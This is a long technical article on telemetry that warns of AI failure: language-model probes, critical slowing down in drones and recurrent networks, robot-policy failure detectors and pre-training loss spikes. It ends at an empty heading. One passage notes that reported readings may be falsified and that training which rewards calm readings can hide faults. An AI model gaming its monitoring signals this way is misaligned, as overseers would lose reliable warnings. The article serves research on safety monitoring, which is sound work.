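# Internal stability telemetry for AI systems: detecting collapse before failure

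## What internal telemetry, collapse and a usable warning are

Internal stability telemetry is a proposed safety measure for AI systems. Instruments inside a model or its training process would take measurements while the system runs, send them to an operator or regulator, and raise an alarm before the system breaks down. Jet engines are already monitored this way. Sensors report temperature and vibration in flight, and mechanics remove an engine whose vibration is climbing before it fails. It is an open question whether any measurement inside a neural network can give a similar warning. The answer depends on what can be measured, what counts as a breakdown, and how often an alarm can be wrong before operators ignore it.

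### What there is to measure

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples and computes the loss, a score of how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. When people later use the network, the weights usually stay fixed and only the inputs change.

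A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. As the model computes these probabilities, each layer of its network produces a set of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader as lists of raw numbers.

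Internal telemetry means measurements from inside a model, reported while it runs, as opposed to grades of its finished answer. The simplest measurement is an output probability. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 97%. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summarizes all the output probabilities in one number. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each.

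Gradients and activations can be measured during training. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) recorded several measurements in 23,788 small training runs. One was the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which shows how consistently the gradient at each of a fixed sample of weights points the same way from one batch of data to the next. Gradient values of +2.0, +2.1 and +1.9 at one weight are mostly signal, whereas +2.0, −2.0 and +0.1 are mostly noise. Another was the growth in the overall size of the weights since the start of training. They also recorded the share of activations in the next-to-last layer that were at or below zero, because a network with many such units has fewer active ones left to learn with.

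A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Someone might train one on activations from answers that later fell into endless repetition and from answers that did not, then run it on new answers as the model writes them. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the technique began as a diagnostic for what information each layer of a frozen network holds (Alain and Bengio, 2016), and researchers later turned it into a safety monitor. A working probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

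### The case for looking inside, and the doubt

The best argument for internal readings is timing. An output test can detect a failure only after the system has produced a bad output. That may be tolerable for a chatbot's answer, but it is much less so for a robot arm or a month-long training run. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks that people often treat as one: classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before the failure begins. Only a warning leaves time to stop or steer the system before any damage occurs.

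*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a system degenerates internally while its validation scores hold steady or even improve. The range of its predictions narrows, its internal representations become less varied, and it gets harder to repair. Output tests are then misleading as well as late, because good scores reassure the operator when intervening would help most.

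*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) develops the optimistic view further, in image recognition. It borrows an idea from medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone understood the biology. A marker for a network is a single number, computed from the network and familiar kinds of data, that forecasts failure on unfamiliar kinds. Chou and colleagues contrast this approach with first building a full mechanistic account of the network, and expect each to inform the other.

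They trained several designs of image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under many different settings. The networks scored between 88% and 95% on familiar test images, yet differed widely in how useful their features were for sorting photographs from classes outside the training set. Networks with lower "effective dimension" did worse on these new classes. The activations that a network produces for all its pictures of cats form a cloud of points, and effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, weighted towards the points that matter for telling cats from other things. The team then took published image networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights, where the newer set was always more accurate on the standard test. Choosing by effective dimension and a companion measure identified the set that transferred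 better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by test accuracy did so in 37%.

This result is real but limited. When the unfamiliar data were corrupted versions of familiar images, plain test accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern did not carry over. On the two largest vision transformers in the comparison, which belong to the same architecture family as today's language models, the markers were right on only 1 of 9 datasets for one model and 4 of 9 for the other. Chou and colleagues leave language models as an open challenge. A marker is also measured only once, before deployment, and it ranks models without predicting when one of them will fail.

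Internal telemetry is open to doubt because there is no agreed healthy state to compare readings with. A jet engine's specification gives a permitted temperature range, but a neural network's internals are produced by training, without a specification. The same reading can therefore mean opposite things. High effective dimension is a good sign among the trained networks that Chou and colleagues studied, but untrained networks also have very high dimension, and they generalise poorly.

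Internal readings may also add little to external ones that are easier to obtain. Naik and colleagues tested this by predicting a run's final accuracy from its loss and accuracy curves over the first five epochs (passes through the data), then adding the gradient and weight readings. The added readings increased the share of variation in final accuracy that the predictor explained in all six of their settings, but the gain ranged from 6 percentage points in the best to less than half a point in the worst, which they call too small to matter in most practical work. For language models, the external readings include text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, works far better than watching its actions and final outputs alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) finds mixed results in comparisons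 of probes with monitors that read only text. Probes did as well or better at predicting whether a response would be safe, but internal methods gave no measurable help to an automated auditor.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the text stays readable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that outside monitoring relies on as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested new models before release. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team expected. This decline makes internal readings more attractive but not more accurate, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are still poorly understood.

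### Three definitions of collapse

People who write about AI systems use "collapse" to mean at least three different things, and a signal that warns of one may be useless for another.

The simplest definition of collapse is performance below a threshold. Naik and colleagues set their thresholds before generating any data. They counted a run of ResNet-18, a standard image network, as failed if its loss diverged numerically or if it finished below 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or below 80% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) applies the same idea to single inputs, counting each misclassified image as a failure. These definitions are easy to check when the correct answers are known.

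Such thresholds scale badly. Naik and colleagues needed six, from 30% to 80%, for small networks that each did a single task. A large language model translates, writes code, summarises contracts and answers medical questions, often with no answer key. Averaging scores across tasks hides the loss of any one of them. If a model scores 90% on each of a hundred tasks and then drops to zero on one, its average falls only to 89.1%.

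Physics and control theory define collapse differently, as entry into a state that the system does not leave. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) treats an AI system in operation as a feedback loop that can switch abruptly from one regime to another. It proposes raising an alarm when the readings swing more widely and each becomes more like the one before. *Inference Headroom Ratio* (2026) gives a specific critical point for collapse, at about 1.19 on the ratio it monitors. As the ratio drops from 1.45 to 0.90, the chance of collapse rises from near zero to near certainty. This result comes from simulation, so the critical value applies to the simulated system and could not be written into a rule for real ones.

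"Does not leave" also needs a time frame. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines stability for AI systems with memory by what happens as time goes to infinity, but an operator can only observe a system for a finite time. The definition must also specify which part of the system is stuck. De Negri and colleagues studied answers that fall into a repeating pattern and stay in it until they reach the length limit, yet the same weights still produced healthy text for other prompts. A deployed system also has parts outside the model that can fail separately, such as the document search that supplies the model with facts, and every reading inside the model can look normal when one of them fails.

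The third definition is loss of recoverability, meaning that a system has collapsed when attempts to fix it stop working. *Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives the most explicit procedure. A tester gives the system a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, sorts its answers into a fixed number of types, and computes the entropy of the distribution over types and the share held by the most common type. The tester then repeatedly applies a corrective measure from a list agreed beforehand, each time from the same starting point, and counts how often the system responds. The system has collapsed if entropy is low, one type dominates and the recovery rate is at or below a set tolerance. The recovery rate distinguishes collapse from specialisation, because a specialised model also gives a narrow range of answers but can still adapt when somebody intervenes.

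This definition comes closest to what an operator wants to know, but its demonstration is much weaker. An unnamed language model was trained on its own outputs for 50 rounds, with an intervention at round 25. It recovered in 3 of 20 trials (15%), below the tolerance of 20%, so the paper classifies it as collapsed. Elsewhere the paper gives a typical tolerance of between 1% and 10%, under which the same system would not have collapsed. It also counts any sufficiently large change in entropy after the intervention as recovery, even a further fall.

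The paper acknowledges that recoverability depends on which remedies are allowed. A large model whose owner keeps saved copies of the weights can nearly always recover if reloading one counts as a remedy, but far more systems will qualify as collapsed if only changing the prompt counts. Testing the definition also requires intervening repeatedly in a system that people may be relying on.

Fluency complicates all three definitions because a language model can be wrong in perfect grammar and with high probability on every token. Entropy is low when a model correctly answers "Paris", but it is also low in a repetition loop, because each repetition makes the next more predictable. A measure that tracks fluency will look healthy in both cases.

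A failure is behaviour outside a stated acceptable limit, and a collapse is a failure from which the system does not recover without outside help. Anyone using these definitions has to specify what counts as the limit, the system and outside help in each case, and those choices can change how early a warning the same signal appears to give. Lawmakers tend to use the term "malfunction" and have their own tests.

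### What a warning has to pass

A warning signal is a measurement with a threshold and a rule for what to do when the measurement crosses it. Many measurements correlate with trouble, but a measurement has to pass seven tests to be usable as a warning.

- Someone defined the failure before looking at the signal. This is laborious even in easy cases. De Negri and colleagues had a language model mark where each loop began and then checked by hand. The reviewers agreed almost always that there was a loop, but kept the marked starting point in only 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.
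- The lead time, meaning the interval between warning and failure, is long enough to act in. Their simplest probe typically raised its first alarm 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus, a Swiss open model, and 137 tokens before it on Llama 3.1. On Mistral 7B the alarm came 108 tokens after the loop had started, which makes it a detector there and not a warning.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of healthy cases in which the warning fires, is low enough for the number of cases under watch.
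- The signal transfers to new conditions. On kinds of prompt left out of its training, the Llama probe still fired on almost every loop, but the share of its alarms that came before the loop fell from 59% to 20%.
- It beats a cheap baseline. De Negri and colleagues tried six simple rules that read only the text, its length or the model's output probabilities. None warned much more often than alarms placed at random, so on two of the three models the probes did earn their keep.
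- A warning leads to a useful action. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026), which wants continuous telemetry on deployed systems, calls it insufficient unless an organisation ties it to decisions, such as blocking an update. Evidence that acting on a warning helps is scarcer than evidence of the warning itself. In the *Inference Headroom Ratio* simulation an automatic controller cut the collapse rate by 26 percentage points, while De Negri and colleagues have yet to try stopping or steering an answer on their probes' alarms.
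- The reading resists falsification. A company that must report its own telemetry may have reasons to report calm, and training that rewards calm readings may produce them without curing the fault.

A signal that fails on transfer or cost can still be worth improving. False alarms need separate treatment because a detector that does very well in a research paper can be nearly useless when the failure is rare.

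### Why rare failures defeat good detectors

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them fail, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector catches 95% of failing sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms, plus 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 healthy sessions. Precision is the share of warnings that a real failure follows, which is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%. At five minutes per check, staff would spend about 840 hours finding 95 failures and would still miss five.

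Catching the last five would barely help, since it would lift precision only to 0.99%. What moves the figure is the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

This detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its original rate, for half of its warnings to be real. How much precision an operator needs depends on what a warning triggers. If a warning only makes the software discard an answer and generate another, a 1% false-alarm rate adds roughly 1% to the computing, which is acceptable. If warnings stop a hospital system or halt an expensive training run, and 99 in 100 are wrong, someone will soon switch them off.

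Research papers usually emphasize AUROC over precision. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random failing case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector in the example gives only a yes or a no, so some pairs tie. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.97, which most readers would consider very good. If half of the million sessions failed, the same detector would still have an AUROC of 0.97, but 475,000 of its 480,000 warnings would be real, a precision of 99%. AUROC stays the same because it compares one failing case with one healthy case, regardless of how many healthy cases there are for each failing one.

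A warning's precision depends on how often runs fail, which is easy to overlook in experimental samples because researchers choose them to include enough failures to study. Naik and colleagues aimed about half the runs in their second round of sampling at the boundary between success and failure, and they caution that their error rates apply to that population, not to ordinary training runs. Their AUROC for predicting failed runs was above 0.99 in every setting, but a laboratory can't calculate the precision for its own runs from that figure without knowing how often they fail.

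When AUROC is scored over whole responses, it also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. De Negri and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial rule that flags an answer only when it reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every looping answer reaches the limit and very few healthy ones do, so the rule scored 0.999 on Apertus, even though it typically fired more than 3,000 tokens after the loop had begun. The probe that typically fired 172 tokens before the loop scored 0.9994. They also ranked 27 probes by AUROC, and the order agreed only weakly with a ranking by how much of the stretch just before a loop each probe flagged. At one layer of Apertus, choosing by AUROC would have selected a probe that flagged less than a third as much of that stretch as another probe they had already trained.

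## Robots and other machines about to lose control

A system that keeps itself steady often recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears instability. This effect, called critical slowing down, can provide a warning without a probe or any examples of failure. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, list epileptic seizures, past climate shifts and lake experiments among the cases where researchers have found it. A group at Delft University of Technology has now looked for it in drones, where a crash makes it fairly clear whether the warning was right.

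### Why a system slows down

The simplest model is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise. Here x is the distance from the steady state, such as a drone's tilt away from level, and the noise is a new random push at each step. The number a is the fraction of the tilt that remains one step later. With a = 0.5 the drone halves its tilt at each step, and with a = 0.95 it removes only 5% of it.

After k steps, a push has shrunk to aᵏ of its original size, so it takes −1/ln(a) steps to fall to 37% (1/e). Each step multiplies the variance of x by a² and adds the noise variance σ², so the variance settles at the value V where V = a²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − a²). The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the next, equals a.

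| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a push left after five steps | 3% | 77% |
| Steps until a push shrinks to 37% | 1.4 | 19.5 |
| Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.5 | 0.95 |

At a = 1 the effects of the pushes never fade, and x wanders off. An engineer can therefore use a list of readings to judge how close such a system is to instability, without knowing its equations. Autocorrelation is a safer sign than variance, because variance also rises when the wind picks up, while autocorrelation in this model does not depend on the strength of the noise.

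In a machine with many interacting parts, the dominant eigenvalue of the machine's equations replaces *a*. The real part of this eigenvalue gives the rate at which the most persistent disturbance decays, and the machine becomes unstable when that rate reaches zero.

### Drones with cut propellers

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues ran the main test on machines and published it in *PNAS* in 2026 as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*. Their 2025 preprint, *Early warning signals for loss of control*, describes the flights. The team used two quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers, and cut pieces off the blade tips of one propeller at a time. A cut blade vibrates, which contaminates the motion sensor readings, and the control software overcorrects. With enough damage, the corrections reinforce themselves, the rotor speeds oscillate, and the drone climbs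 out of control, which the team calls a flyaway. Collapse here means loss of control, an instability from which recovering in time is difficult or impossible.

The autonomous drone couldn't fly stably with 30% blade damage, so the team flew it 247 times at 0%, 10% and 15%. In each flight, it hovered or followed a set path for about a minute, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The team also made 120 hovering flights with a human-piloted drone, whose control software tolerated up to 55% damage. They sampled each rotor's speed 500 times a second, subtracted a very short moving average to remove slow changes, and computed the autocorrelation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. Rotor speed is a suitable signal because it reflects both the controller's commands and the drone's response.

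Autocorrelation rose with damage on both drones. On the autonomous one, a random reading from a damaged flight was higher than a random reading from an undamaged flight 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15% (AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.76). The result at 10% is only a little better than guessing, although at that level the drone still followed its path almost as well as an undamaged one. At 15%, it sometimes lost control in demanding flight.

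The preprint gives no lead times or false-alarm rates, and the experiment could hardly have produced them. The team set the damage level before each flight and analysed only flights that ended without a crash, so there was no failure from which to measure lead time. The shift in autocorrelation was also small, typically 0.027 at 15% damage on readings centred near 0.5. If rotor speeds followed the simple model exactly, the autocorrelation from a single 0.6-second window would have a standard error of about 0.05, so the shift would show over a whole flight but not in one window. Detection over a whole flight is good enough for a mechanic deciding whether to ground a drone. The readings also picked up a difference nobody had built in. Damage at the back raised them more than damage at the front, probably because the battery is at the back.

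### From a shift to a countdown

Lead times come from a follow-up by the same group, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), which covers 91 real losses of control in four other quadrotors. In 83 of these, a drone spun at up to 2,000 degrees a second until delays in its motors made it tumble. The other eight were flyaways. For the spins, the paper counts failure from the moment the drone had rolled or pitched past 90 degrees.

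The detector compares the latest autocorrelation values with those from normal flight and those expected near instability. Several copies run at once, each with a different time window. The copies with shorter windows should respond first, and the team uses the gaps between the copies' alarms to estimate the time left before instability.

The alarm preceded or caught 90 of the 91 losses of control, and in the remaining flight it fired before the spin had begun. Forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds before the loss of control, and about 0.44 seconds before it on average for the smallest drone. The alarm also fired in five of the 31 flights that stayed under control, a false-alarm rate of 16%, though 31 flights are too few to estimate the rate precisely. One of those five alarms had some basis, because the drone's rotors were oscillating in a way that often led to a flyaway.

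A human pilot could do little in 0.44 seconds, but the drone's controller updates 4,000 times a second, so it would have about 1,760 updates in which to react. The group hasn't tested whether the controller could save the drone, because the detector doesn't choose a corrective action and they leave prevention to future work.

On new drones, the detector was better at warning of flyaways than at forecasting their timing. After tuning it on one drone, the team applied it to the two that had flyaways and detected all eight flyaways. The time forecasts were off by an average of about 3.1 seconds on one drone and 0.7 seconds on the other. To transfer the detector, the team had to use each drone's own normal flights for comparison and change the averaging windows for one of them.

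### What slowing leaves out

Rising autocorrelation doesn't show how close a system is to failure. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole, and varied the force that tips the pole over. Autocorrelation rose from 0.74 at normal force to 0.79 at double and 0.83 at two and a half times, with no falls in 100 runs at each setting. At triple force the pole fell in 98 runs. Autocorrelation gave an early warning, since it had already risen at double force, when the pole's average error was about the same as at half the normal force. But a single alarm level would not have suited both this experiment and a second one, in which the team made the cart lighter instead. There, the pole fell once in 100 runs at a reading of 0.79, and in every run when the team halved the mass again.

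The reading also depends on what the machine is doing. In real flights by van Beers and colleagues, a drone that had lost about 14.5% of one rotor's thrust gave the same reading as a healthy drone while it hovered. The readings differed only when it flew figures of eight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems* that most such signals can warn of a transition but not locate it. Masuda (2026) likewise writes in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* that these signals have a limited ability to forecast when a transition will happen.

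Some failures, such as a rotor snapping in mid-flight, happen without any slowing beforehand. A stable system is like a ball resting in a bowl. If the bowl gets shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after a push. But a hard knock can throw the ball out even when the bowl is as steep as ever, and so can moving the bowl too quickly for the ball to follow.

*Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (Huang, Bathiany and colleagues, 2024) tested the sliding bowl in 300,000 simulated runs. All had the same fast change in conditions and differed only in their random noise. About 37% tipped. Beforehand, autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the runs that tipped and those that didn't, and variance rose in both. But a neural network trained on examples of both could predict the outcome with about 60% accuracy 100 steps ahead and 95% accuracy 10 steps ahead.

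Rising autocorrelation is a less reliable warning when a system is about to start oscillating. In a simulated predator–prey system near that point, Bury and colleagues found that variance rose as usual but autocorrelation fell. As such a system approaches instability, its lag-1 autocorrelation tends to cos θ, where θ is the angle of the cycle that the disturbance turns through between readings. This limit is close to 1 only when θ is small. A 20 Hz oscillation read 500 times a second turns 14 degrees per reading, so the limit is 0.97 and rising autocorrelation still works as a warning. At 80 readings a second, the same oscillation turns 90 degrees per reading and the limit is zero.

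Critical slowing down may not give a useful warning even in systems that fit the theory. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) showed that standard models of honeybee colonies do slow down before they collapse. They then examined temperature records from ten hives, five of which were infested with mites and died. Autocorrelation rose in many of the dying hives, but also in healthy ones. Its AUROC was 0.48 on daily averages and 0.38 on readings taken every 20 minutes, both worse than guessing. Average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. In simulation, the slowing took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, which is far too long for a bee colony. Ten hives are a small sample. The hives also lacked two advantages that the robotic drones had, which were hundreds of readings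 a second and a measurement taken inside the control loop.

### Which neural networks can slow down

The theory applies only when a system's state at one step affects its state at the next, the system has a steady state to return to, and conditions change slowly compared with its recovery.

A recurrent network meets the first requirement because it takes its own previous state as an input. The smallest example has one unit, h(t+1) = tanh(w·h(t)) + noise. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so the weight w corresponds to a. A small disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in 1.4 steps at w = 0.5 and in 19.5 steps at w = 0.95. Above w = 1, the resting state is unstable and the unit settles at a high or a low value. In a larger network, w is replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how a small change in each unit affects every unit one step later.

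*Network Critical Slowing Down* (2022) proves a related result for certain networks of coupled oscillators. The recovery rate falls to zero at the transition, and the pattern of the lingering disturbance shows where in the network the problem is. Liu and colleagues weakened the connections in a recurrent network model of brain activity until the activity abruptly collapsed. They trained a separate network to estimate the critical point in advance from 20 successive readings. These results come from mathematical models and don't show that slowing would give a useful warning in a large trained network.

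Training is also a loop, since each update starts from the weights that the last one left. Near a minimum of the loss, the distance from the minimum in a direction with curvature c follows e(t+1) = (1 − ηc)·e(t), where η is the step size, so a = 1 − ηc. Training becomes unstable when ηc passes 2, which is where a = −1. The weights then overshoot the minimum and land on the other side at every step. As a approaches −1, variance still grows, because its formula contains a², but autocorrelation falls towards −1, so a monitor built to look for autocorrelation near +1 would miss the instability.

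A language-model agent on a long task reads its own earlier output, so its mistakes can persist and grow. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) gives a theoretical model of coordination through feedback and memory, in which disagreement fades more slowly as the coupling nears a critical strength. The theory assumes a steady state, which is hard to find in a real agent. An agent that writes software moves from reading to editing to testing, and a trend in its measurements may only mean that it has reached the next stage. The theory better fits an agent that does one job continuously, such as balancing the load on a group of servers.

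It doesn't apply to a single forward pass, in which an input goes through each layer once, because there is no next step at which a disturbance could fade. The layers can't be treated as time steps either, because each has its own weights. If an image classifier sees a stream of unrelated photographs, any correlation between its successive activations reflects the order of the photographs.

A robot policy can fall between these cases. Even if the network has no memory, its actions change what the camera sees next, so the robot and its surroundings form a feedback loop. But a robot arm reaching for a cup isn't staying near a steady state, and when an object suddenly blocks the camera, the change is fast, so slowing can't be expected to come before it.

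### A probe inside a robot policy

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a trained probe on that kind of failure. OpenVLA is a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In a simulator, it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks, but in only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They marked the moment of failure as the first time the robot took the wrong object, dropped something or made almost no progress for 25 steps. If none of these happened, they used the time limit.

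Mahato and Ren recorded one set of activations per step and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. In attempts with the rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for picking out the last 15 steps, meaning that a step close to the failure scored higher than an earlier step 97% of the time. The comparison used only attempts that failed, so it shows that the probe could help an operator judge when a failing attempt is about to go wrong, but it is little evidence that the probe could help them judge whether the current attempt will fail.

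The area under the precision-recall curve was much lower, at 0.352. The curve plots the share of flagged steps that are really close to failure against the share of all close-to-failure steps that the probe catches, at every possible threshold. The area is roughly an average precision, so about two flags in three were wrong. That is still far better than chance, which would score about 0.03, judging by the weakest probe. The measure also slightly understates how useful the probe is, because it counts a flag long before the last 15 steps as an error, even though stopping early would do no harm in an attempt that was going to fail anyway.

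The baseline, action disagreement, shifted the image slightly several times and measured how much the robot's chosen actions varied. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. OpenVLA's actions became no less consistent as it approached failure, so an operator watching for erratic commands would have had no warning. This is the best evidence in the study for monitoring the network's internals, although Mahato and Ren didn't test a monitor that only watches the camera images.

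When the image shifted sideways instead of being partly covered, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 and its precision-recall area to 0.062. A robot's owner can't know in advance which disturbance the robot will face, so these lower figures are probably a better guide to performance in a new setting. They may still be too high, because every test reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training attempts, and the probe could be partly recognising familiar scenes.

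The alarm was also noisy. When its threshold was set so that 95% of steps on normal images stayed below it, the probe gave 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on those images, enough to stop the robot more than three times per attempt if every warning triggered a stop. Some of those warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 attempts even with a clear view.

### Thresholds with a known error rate

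Part of that noise comes from setting the threshold step by step. A rule that flags only 5% of steps can still flag many attempts, because each attempt has well over a hundred steps and any of them can set off the alarm. Several newer detectors use a method called conformal prediction to set the threshold for the whole attempt instead.

The basic version takes the highest detector score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 90th of these values in ascending order. A new successful run will cross the threshold only if its highest score ranks among the top 10 of the 100. If the new run is interchangeable with the old ones, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run is 10%. Setting the threshold requires no failed runs, and the method works whatever the score measures.

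*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses almost exactly this rule. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold vary during the run, since a score that is normal while the arm reaches may be alarming while it should be holding still. The start of each failure was marked by hand, frame by frame, which makes the paper's timing more trustworthy than an automatic rule would. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold from normal runs alone, but leaves out the small-sample correction and so treats its error rate as approximate. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), tested on six tasks with real robots, raises an alarm if either of two detectors fires. That catches more kinds of failure, but two detectors with false alarm rates of 5% each could interrupt up to 10% of good runs.

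The guarantee limits how often the detector interrupts good runs, but not how many failures it misses. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a warehouse robot that makes 1,000 successful picks a day would stop unnecessarily about 100 times a day. Early alarms don't prove much by themselves either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* notes that a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

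The bigger weakness is that these detectors assume new runs resemble the old ones, when a warning matters most if conditions have changed. *SAFECAST* (2026) observes that designers generally calibrate the detectors under the original conditions, and tries to fix this by adding altered scenes to both training and calibration. This should help with changes similar to the ones its designers anticipated.

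*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) aims to identify the type of failure as well as predict it, which is useful because an operator would respond differently to a slipping grip than to a wrong target. On real-robot tasks that its probe had seen in training, the best version identified the right type 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On unseen tasks, the same version was right 16% of the time.

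### A general sign or a trained one

Detectors based on slowing have the advantage where failure data is rare or expensive to collect. Van Beers and colleagues assumed that autocorrelation near failure lies between 0.9 and 1, instead of using their recorded data on loss of control. On the drone where they tried this, the detector still caught all 34 losses of control, but its warnings came slightly later. In their comparison, recurrent networks trained on failures of the same small drone gave earlier warnings, but the slowing detector raised at least 83% fewer alarms before the dangerous spin had begun.

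Using slowing as a warning requires normal readings from the same machine, a fast measurement inside the control loop, and a failure that builds up gradually. A worn bearing or a badly tuned controller fits that description, but a covered camera doesn't. In that case, a probe can respond to what the network has just seen. The probe needs a collection of labelled failures, and the OpenVLA results suggest that the collection has to include something close to the next disturbance. A robot could use slowing to check its motors and control software and a probe to check its understanding of the task, but the two would need a shared limit on false alarms.

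## Pre-training runs that diverge

Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of making a language model. During this stage, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Engineers log measurements at every step, so a failure leaves a detailed record. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, usually followed by a recovery. In a divergence, the loss rises and doesn't come back down.

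*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has unusually complete records of both. It compares each step's loss with the median over the most recent 1% of the run:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median, and the constant puts it on the scale of a standard deviation. A spike starts when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps. Its training had 154 spikes on the path that led to the finished model and 222 on stretches that the team discarded.

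Some of these spikes were harmless. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step (a z-score of about 15) and training continued unaffected. Another began at step 84,114, raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4, and still hadn't settled 433 steps later. The team restarted from step 82,001, losing about 2,500 steps, or some 85 billion tokens of training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little damage, from wide ones, which can push a model's benchmark scores close to random guessing.

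Collapse here means a wide spike or divergence that ends only when someone reloads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or changes the settings. Collapses are hard to count by this definition because the K2-Horizon team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint after a spike, and some of those spikes might have settled by themselves. In 40 cases the team went further back, by as much as 4,217 steps.

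### What engineers log

The loss is the basic signal of divergence. K2-Horizon's monitor checked it every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once. This check only detects a spike after it has happened. The thresholds also go out of date. When the team changed the data mixture halfway through, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it was still 0.98 at the end, so 0.97 no longer separated good steps from bad ones.

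Engineers also log the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, and usually cap it so that one odd batch can't move the weights too far. The size of the activations matters because many networks rescale them between layers. If the activations entering the last rescaling grow, the gradients passing back through it shrink, and the network learns more slowly.

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and each layer has many attention heads that do this separately. A head multiplies each token's activations by one weight matrix to get a query vector and by another to get a key vector. The attention score for two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, but with scores of 200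 and 100 the second weight is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A head with scores like these puts almost all its weight on one token, and training can hardly correct it because small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

According to *Motif 3* (2026), another model report, this reading adds almost no work because the attention software already tracks the largest scores as it runs. The model's developers could therefore check every head every ten steps.

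### PaLM and the search for a cause

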